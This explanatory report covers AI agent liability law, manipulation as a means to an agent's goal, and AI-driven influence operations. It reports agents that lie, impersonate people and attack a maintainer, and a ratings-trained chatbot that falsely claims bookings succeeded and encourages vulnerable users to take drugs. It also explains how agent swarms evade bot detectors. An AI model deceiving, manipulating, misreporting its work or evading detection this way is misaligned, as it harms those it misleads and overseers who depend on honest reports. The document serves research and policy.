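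Insurance works best when accidents are independent, but agents built on the same model may all fail together. For example, an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a £100,000 claim, would expect to pay £1 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will usually pay around ten a year. If they all arise together from one faulty update, it will pay nothing in most years and £1 billion in a bad one. Few insurers could offer that cover cheaply, so governments might have to limit payouts or provide a public fund. Mukherjee and Chang suggest no-fault funds for widespread, smaller harms, modelled on the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

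### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU is strengthening product liability through its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

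Several provisions suit AI agents well. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Foreseeability still matters, because manufacturers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. They can't use this defence merely because they failed to look for the defect.

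The directive covers only some kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property unless they used it only for work, and for lost data if they never used it for work. The caterer's rival would get nothing, because it is a company claiming lost profits. A European company in PocketOS's position could not claim for its business data, and a person in Shambaugh's position could not claim for damage to their reputation.

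The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which might have helped these victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

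Britain's product liability rules are narrower than the EU's. A&O Shearman explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a car. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing how the Act treats software.

### Court cases and a Californian statute

The early rulings concern simpler systems. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That year, an American court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which makes applicant-screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Neither case involved an AI agent that devised its own harmful steps towards a lawful goal. The UKJT statement notes that English courts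 do not appear to have applied negligence to an AI failure.

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the statute leaves that harder question to the courts.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes another pending case, filed by Florida on 1 June. The claims include negligence and strict liability, but the case concerns ChatGPT, not an agent acting on its own. California's case over the Hugging Face attack is closer to the problem, although the state is suing to protect the public. A business in the position of the caterer's rival would still have to bring its own claim, probably without a precedent for how a court will describe the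 harm.

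## How influencing people becomes a means to an agent's goal

When an agent's goal depends on someone else's decision, changing that person's mind can become one of the agent's sub-tasks. The caterer's agent lied to the school because it could win the contract only if the school chose its client. Similarly, an agent running a petition needs people to sign it, and an agent seeking a refund needs a shop worker to approve it.

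### Four dimensions of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper treats these as components of a definition because philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, even between humans.

Suppose the petition agent writes two emails. The first says that the hospital plans to close a ward, links to the board's minutes and asks the reader to sign. The second falsely says that the petition closes at midnight.

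A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. If training rewarded the agent for signatures, the agent has an incentive to send whichever email collects more. A system has intent, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. The midnight claim is intentional if the agent included it because urgency brings in signatures, but not if the agent copied the deadline from last year's template.

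Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Both readers know that the email is meant to get their signature, but the second doesn't know that the deadline is there only to rush her. One test of harm is whether she would have been better off without the action. With more time, she might have decided not to sign.

The first email is persuasion and the second is manipulation. For Carroll and colleagues, the difference is that a persuaded person knows about the influence and accepts it. Someone who knows about it but doesn't accept it has been coerced. They count deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also work through true statements. For example, you could keep a friend off a plane by telling him about recent crashes. The petition agent could similarly send a list of real hospital deaths to a woman whose father is about to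 have an operation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an objective that is hidden from them. The midnight email doesn't fit this definition well, because its objective is obvious. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) focus on whether the influence bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by misrepresenting information. This criterion suits agents better, since a petition agent has little reason to hide its goal.

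No definition of manipulation settles every case. For example, a graphic photograph on a cigarette packet affects people's feelings without telling them anything new, yet few would call it manipulation.

### Whether manipulation requires human-like intent

A program can manipulate people without wanting anything, in the sense Carroll and colleagues use. Their notion of intent concerns only how a system works towards an objective, and they say explicitly that it implies nothing about a mind. Attributing intent to a system also doesn't excuse its designers. Even humans may manipulate others without intending to. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Anthropic describes its own models in the hacking incidents in similar terms.

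In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook goes further and does not require intent. He calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her acting against her higher-order goals, meaning the goals she has chosen on reflection. For example, a video recommender rewarded for watch time is adversarial to someone who is trying to get more sleep, even if it contains no representation of her sleep or her wish for more of it.

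Crook's approach is useful for spotting harm, but knowing a system's intent still helps predict what it will do next. If the false deadline came from an old template, correcting the template fixes the problem, whereas an agent that planned the deadline may replace it with another trick. Researchers could test for a plan by replaying the task in a simulation where deadlines no longer bring in signatures. An agent that then drops the deadline and tries a different kind of pressure was probably using it for its effect on people. This adapts a test for agency that Carroll and colleagues discuss, which checks whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions have different consequences.

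### When a plan needs someone's consent

An agent can arrive at manipulation through ordinary planning. Suppose a personal agent asks a shop for a partial refund on a television after a price cut. A shop worker has to approve the refund, so the agent needs the worker to believe that the purchase qualifies. If it does, the agent can quote the shop's policy. If the deadline passed yesterday, the agent could still seek a refund by asking for a favour, misstating the date, inventing a family emergency or threatening a bad review.

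The user asked only for the refund. Any model that can plan and write well can find these routes without special training in influence. The AISI agent that posed as an independent reviewer to win over a maintainer had started with a hacking exercise, and the attack on Scott Shambaugh came after he refused a code change.

Akbulut and colleagues tested what a model does when it has a goal and a free choice of methods. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to push them towards one side. One version of the instructions also required particular manipulative techniques, and another prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

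Another AI model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as false urgency, appeals to guilt and maligning opponents. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. At the lower rate, about 350 of 4,000 replies from a petition agent would contain at least one. Some of these cues might be fair, since an appeal to fear can be reasonable if the danger is real. The experiment assigned the model to persuade, so it can't show how often an agent with some other goal would turn to persuasion.

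In the policy experiments, people who talked to either version changed their views more than those who read the cards, and more of them agreed to sign a petition. The two versions' effects did not differ significantly, although one version used manipulative cues more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's views, while maligning others and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, but if they reflect real effects, an agent that keeps whatever works would stop appealing to fear and guilt and continue to malign others and cast doubt on people's surroundings.

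### Systems that learn to change people

The second route to manipulation runs through training. Consider a news app that learns from how long people read. Let sₜ be a reader's state on day t, including her mood and beliefs, and let aₜ be the article the app shows her. The reward r(sₜ, aₜ) is the number of minutes she reads, and the article also affects her state the next day:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

total reward = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

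Each article therefore affects her total reading time in two ways. She spends time reading it today, and it changes her as a reader, which affects how much she reads tomorrow. The total does not measure whether she wanted to change.

Suppose she reads one article a day and, while she is calm, spends five minutes on a balanced article and three on an angry one. After three days of angry articles, she becomes angry herself and spends eight minutes on each one after that. Over n days, where n is at least three, she spends 5n minutes reading if the articles are balanced and 3 × 3 + 8(n − 3), or 8n − 15, if they are angry.

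| Days | Balanced articles | Angry articles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 30 | 150 minutes | 225 minutes |

An app that maximised each day's reading separately would never show her an angry article, but one that maximised her reading over a month would do better by making her angry first, even if she would have hated the idea. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of incentive as a path from the system's action, through the person, to the system's reward. A system with too little data or training may not find such a path even when it exists.

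Researchers first worked out how influencing people can become a means to a system's goal by studying recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh called the problem user tampering. In their simulation, a recommender learned to polarise users with its early suggestions because polarised users were easier to please later. In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating the preference shifts that a recommender would induce and penalising those that depart too far from how people would have changed anyway. But that baseline is hard to define. It could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's app or no app at all, and the result depends on which is chosen.

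Evidence from real platforms is suggestive but weaker. Carroll and colleagues note that the spread of clickbait and angry posts is what one would expect if recommenders had learned to exploit people's reactions, though other explanations are possible. They also note that companies have had to demote such content deliberately. Some platforms have considered optimising for longer-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. But a longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to change the user, as in the example.

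### Training a chatbot on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people to get good ratings. The chatbot was initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones and repeated the process.

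In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when they heard about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from clues in their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The clues often suggested that a user was gullible or overdependent, but the chatbot also targeted users whose backgrounds indicated neither trait.

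A tester who sampled 100 users at random would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

The safeguards worked only partly. Safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though they improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot began discouraging people from travelling instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct. The chatbot's written reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

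No real person took part, so the results depend on how well a language model imitates human ratings. The conversations were also very short. When the researchers tried longer ones of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The study therefore provides good evidence that a system can learn whom to manipulate, but little about gradual change over weeks.

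There has been at least one milder real-world case. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

### How far AI can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the largest study of AI persuasion. The researchers used language models to try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

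The most effective of eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which should calm some fears about agents that know a lot about their targets. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, but about 30% of the factual claims in those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

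Hause Lin and colleagues studied elections in the US, Canada and Poland for a paper in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI for six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A commentary by Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that voters' views shifted by two to three points and that about a third of the shift remained after a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the influence was not covert, but open persuasion can still manipulate. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), one of the researchers warns that even arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

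AI can now also persuade people in text conversations better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat every group it was compared with, including championship debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. People could hardly tell when it was wrong, since whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. An agent that answers thousands of people at once would have this advantage in every conversation.

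### Getting people to act

The petition agent needs signatures, and changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily get them to sign. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that asked people to sign one of eight real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

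The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's views of a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies at getting them to sign, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2, and a mixture of all the techniques added 23.7. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause.

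If the petition agent compared several appeals and kept the one that drew the most signatures, it could easily drop the most informative one. This isn't necessarily manipulative, since helping a willing person to act can be a service.

These effects on opinion fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading matters less when an agent's goal is a single act, because a signature, payment or approved code change still counts if the person later changes their mind.

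### Weeks instead of one conversation

Most of these experiments paid people to have a single conversation, but an assistant that people use every day has far more time to influence them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether that extra time makes covert influence stronger.

Researchers built an AI assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that, whenever the subject fitted naturally, quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

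Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion shifted answers by about one percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But that can't be the only reason. Passing remarks apparently also persuade people much less than an argument does. Even if all the change occurred among the other 60%, the effect on them was only about 0.057 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

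The assistant could change people's opinions even when it acted covertly. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly favoured social media in its conversations with half of them. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

This is the best available evidence against the idea that an assistant can slowly reshape its users' politics without their noticing. It is less reassuring about agents, because the assistant had to wait for an opening and could make its point only once in a relevant conversation. A petition agent can start the conversation, choose whom to approach, return after a refusal and drop appeals that don't work. No comparable experiment has tested an agent with those freedoms. Such an agent would still have to get people's attention, which the participants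 in these studies were paid to give.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It covers selling or using a system that deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques are meant to, or do, materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

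The words "or the effect" matter most for agents, because they mean a regulator doesn't have to show that the campaigners, or the company behind the agent, wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, confirm that the harm doesn't have to be intended. They make an exception for distortion caused by factors outside the system that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. An agent's own choice of sub-task is hardly outside the system, so the exception probably wouldn't help the campaigners.

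"Purposefully" is more awkward, because it may seem to require a person with a purpose, and courts have not yet settled whether it does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before lawmakers settled the final text, proposes using a definition of intent like Carroll and colleagues', based on reasoning or planning in the system itself. Under that definition, a deadline that the agent invented to create urgency would count as purposeful, unlike one copied from an old template.

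Proof would be difficult but sometimes possible. Suppose the agent tested its emails by sending the false deadline to 2,000 people and an honest version to another 2,000. If the first group produced 240 signatures and the second 180, the deadline accounted for about 60 of the 240. Nobody could identify the 60 people it misled, but the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group. The campaigners may have this evidence without knowing it, because the comparison would be in the agent's log.

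The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Signing a petition a day too early rarely does anyone serious harm, so the midnight email would probably be legal under Article 5. The case against the therapy chatbot that encouraged vulnerable people to take drugs would be much stronger. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, but a ban that requires significant harm may not cover them. EU consumer law is stricter in this respect. It already forbids traders to rush buyers by falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, whether or not the buyer suffers serious harm. That rule would apply to an agent that sells holidays, but not to one that collects signatures.

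### The code of practice and unplanned influence

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies at an earlier stage. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce four main risks, including harmful manipulation. The chapter focuses on manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it isn't designed to catch a single misleading petition.

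A regulator can enforce such a commitment without knowing which sub-tasks an agent will choose, by checking whether the developer ran suitable tests and acted on the results. Google's experiments are an example of such tests, and some of their results first appeared in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro. But the results differed between subjects and between countries, so a good result for investment advice in Britain is weak evidence about health advice in India. They also came from conversations in which the model already had instructions to persuade. Testing agents would require giving them an ordinary task that they can't complete through honest persuasion, and counting how often they resort to other means.

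It may also be unclear which of the companies behind an agent should be held to account. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, who found that European law gives duties to particular roles that don't neatly match an agent's whole workflow. It also reports that responsibility becomes harder to trace with each further step in a long chain of actions.

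Article 5 is therefore most likely to work against a product that manipulates many users in the same way, because a regulator can run the product and observe the manipulation. It will be much harder to use against an agent that makes up a deadline once, in one campaign, when the operator has deleted the log.

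## Influence on public debate and collective decisions

A false deadline that brings in 60 extra signatures does little harm to each person who signed. But the council that receives the petition uses the total to judge how many residents care, and the total is now too high. If many campaigns use agents that invent deadlines, the council can no longer learn much from any petition.

Someone can deliberately distort public decisions by running a group of agents that pose as people. Agents can also distort these decisions while openly serving their users, by choosing what those users read, buy and sign. And many unconnected agents can push public decisions in the same direction without anyone planning it.

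### Coordinated agents that pose as people

Suppose a council is deciding whether to close a hospital, and a property company wants the land. On a local forum, 24 residents have argued against closure and 16 in favour. The company's AI agents then pose as 20 more residents, all in favour. Support for closure on the forum now appears to be 60% instead of 40%, although no resident has changed their mind.

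*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. By this definition, the agents also adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

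Platforms usually find fake accounts by looking for behaviour that is too similar to be a coincidence, but swarms of AI agents could avoid leaving such evidence. For example, if two accounts each post once an hour at a random minute, the chance that they pick the same minute is 1 in 60. The chance of this happening ten hours in a row is (1/60)¹⁰, or about one in 600 quadrillion, so a match like that almost certainly means that one program runs both accounts.

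| What a swarm could do | Why a detector built for repetitive bots would miss it |
|---|---|
| Coordinate locally, with only occasional contact with a central controller | The accounts follow no common schedule |
| Map a social network and tailor appeals to each community | Accounts with the same goal write different things to different people |
| Imitate people, with realistic photos, local slang and irregular posting times | The wording and timing don't repeat |
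| Test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work | The pattern changes after the detector has learned it |
| Stay active for months or years | Each account has an ordinary history and no sudden burst of activity |

News Arena India reports that Botometer, a tool for finding social media bots, could not distinguish one group of AI-run accounts from human ones. Models trained to recognise AI-written text also failed. Researchers at the University of Southern California found that even simple agents can coordinate and amplify each other without human control (USC Viterbi, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, 2026). This finding gives little indication of how many people would believe the agents.

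A swarm may not need to persuade anyone directly. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they may keep quiet if they think they are in a small minority. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, report that participants at a 2025 Oxford symposium described how an operator could exploit this. The operator's accounts would post cute animals and lifestyle tips until they had large followings, and then, before an election, start hinting at what "everyone" believes.

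### Operations that AI companies have found

The closest documented case to a swarm is a commercial service that Anthropic banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude kept each persona consistent, wrote its comments, and decided whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. Nothing they posted went viral, but the operator wanted long, steady contact that promoted moderate positions, and view counts measure that kind of influence poorly.

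In most other known operations, people do the planning and use AI to help them write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

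The user's reports described a huge effort, with 300 operators in one province alone and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. But the campaign's YouTube videos about Takaichi had at most four views each, and its most successful meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user also reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

An operation that fails to reach the public can still silence a critic. The same user claimed more success against individuals. Operators had reportedly provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that searches for his name returned impostors.

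Later operations also reached few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers accounts that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In internal notes, the operators recommended building believable everyday personas, testing topics on different audiences, and keeping accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Most posts received little or no engagement.

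OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate effort built around a sham think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site. Those posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

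Similar accounts have appeared around elections. Graphika's *Deepfakes, noise, and doubt* reports a network of 176 fake accounts on X before Colombia's March 2026 parliamentary elections and interprets it as an attempt to create noise rather than persuade. OECD's *AI-Generated Avatars Spread Pro-Trump Disinformation Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) records realistic AI-generated people posing as Trump supporters on several platforms.

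Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, described such uses of AI as "new tools to do the same old job" in KERO's *Evolution, not revolution*. His description fits most public cases, but those cases are a biased sample because an AI company can find only operations that use its own models. The Chinese operators, for example, also ran open models on their own computers.

People who run influence operations are also adapting. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* studied X accounts that promote Russia or China, hide any government connection, and either automate their posts or misrepresent who they are. According to Cyber Security News, the operators of these accounts have halved their output while improving its quality, and they imitate human sleep patterns and reuse old accounts instead of opening new ones. A fall in suspicious posts is therefore weak evidence that influence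 operations are declining.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

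According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on replies that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style.

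The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Forum style | 9% | 5–14% |
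| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

Personal information made almost no difference, which matches the small effect of tailoring in the British experiments on political opinions. The large gap between AI and people is harder to interpret, because the human baseline includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly, while each AI reply had been chosen over other drafts. The personalised replies still ranked in the 99th percentile when compared with individual users who commented regularly.

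The researchers also excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If posters who stayed unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rates would be too high. A delta also shows only that someone conceded a point that day.

Some replies cited invented personal experience as evidence. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A poster who gave the counsellor a delta may have been trusting professional experience that did not exist. A later analysis of 1,532 of the comments, *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), examines how the accounts used identity and claims to authority. It notes that the experiment was already over when users and moderators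 objected.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

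Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands against the university and the team, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish.

The team's defence is a better reason for not warning the people who posted than for not asking the moderators. Warning each poster would have changed the responses, but the team could have asked the moderators, who had worked with other researchers before. The chance that they might refuse was a poor reason not to ask. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. That method can't show whether real users would notice an AI among them.

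No user voiced a suspicion during the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the experiment's accounts before the researchers disclosed them (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The accounts still posted 1,783 comments in about four months, according to The Decoder (*Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*).

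### Personal agents that choose for their users

A personal agent can influence public debate without pretending to be anyone or saying anything false. Suppose a resident asks her agent for the local news each morning. The agent has learned that she skips stories about the council, so it leaves out the public consultation on the hospital, and she misses the deadline to comment.

Simon and colleagues report that participants at the Oxford symposium welcomed this kind of personalisation for choosing a restaurant but worried about it for politics, where citizens also need unwelcome facts and some shared understanding of events. They cite a 2025 survey in which 7% of people worldwide, and about twice that share of under-35s, had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week.

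Summaries can also hide how old or reliable their sources are. One participant asked a model about bringing cured ham home from Spain and was wrongly told it was allowed. The answer was out of date because of new restrictions, which appeared only in the underlying search results.

The company behind the agent is the larger worry. A social media company decides what people see on its own platform, but a company that runs personal agents could influence its users' dealings with every shop, newspaper and public office they contact through an agent. It may also profit from steering them, as Meta could once it charges businesses for sales through Muse. If ten million people each bought one thing a week through an agent, changing one choice in 100 would redirect 100,000 purchases a week, and few buyers would have reason to notice.

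Trust could make an agent more persuasive than an advertisement. Most earlier technologies for mass persuasion sent messages in one direction, and their effects were often small. An agent that has helped someone for years is more like an adviser, and whoever controls it, including anyone who later buys the company, could exploit that relationship. The eight-week study of covert persuasion found almost no effect, which is a reason to doubt that agents would be so persuasive, but nobody has run a comparable experiment over several years.

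Outsiders may be able to influence these agents too, by changing what their models learn. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its main target appears to be the software that collects text for training AI models.

Personal agents could also strengthen democracy. An agent that worked only for its user could compare newspapers' accounts of the hospital plan, warn her about a false deadline, and help her appeal against a decision. It could help neighbours organise when none of them has time for meetings. People are more likely to get such agents if they can easily switch companies.

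Even a perfectly loyal agent should not do everything for its user. Suppose residents let their agents sign any petition that fits their politics. An agent running a petition could then collect 10,000 signatures from other agents in minutes, without any resident reading the petition. Even if the total accurately predicted what residents would say if asked, the process would remove the arguments between neighbours that sometimes change people's minds. People on the losing side are also more likely to accept a decision if they can see how the council reached it.

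Agents are likely to do the most damage where public institutions are already weak, because independent courts, local newspapers and civic associations give people ways to check what an agent tells them and to challenge those who use agents against them. Strengthening these institutions would help regardless of what form agents take.

### Many separate agents pushing the same way

Suppose 1,000 residents sincerely oppose the closure of a local clinic, and each asks a personal agent to write to the council. Nearly all the agents run on a few companies' models, so most of the letters repeat the same doubtful estimate of how many patients would lose care. A councillor might mistake the letters for 1,000 independent judgements.

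Statisticians can calculate how many independent estimates a group of similar ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. If ρ is only 0.1, the average of 1,000 estimates is about as reliable as the average of ten independent ones, and 10,000 estimates would be hardly better. The residents' agents cause this problem without any intent to deceive, unlike a swarm, which would cause it deliberately.

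Competition can also push agents in the same direction. If every campaign's agent separately discovers that an invented deadline brings in signatures, honest campaigns will fall behind and some may copy the tactic. Residents will then learn to ignore deadlines, so the campaigns will lose most of their advantage and a true warning that a consultation closes tonight will no longer work.

So far, the argument for this mechanism relies more on reasoning than on observed harm. One possible example is in banking, where Simon and colleagues mention that interactions between price-setting agents could lead to fines from competition authorities.

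### Why the usual safeguards fail at this scale

A developer can test whether a personal agent writes polite and accurate letters. But the harm in the hospital example depends on how many other agents send the same estimate that week, which the developer can't learn by testing a single agent. The developer could simulate thousands of agents, but would have to guess how competitors' products behave.

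Monitoring is similarly incomplete, because each company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hostile operators rarely use only one platform and may use several AI models at different stages. In the Chinese case, OpenAI could read the progress reports, but other models produced some of the content and each platform saw only the posts on its own site. One platform might see just five new accounts that favour closing a hospital, which would not look suspicious.

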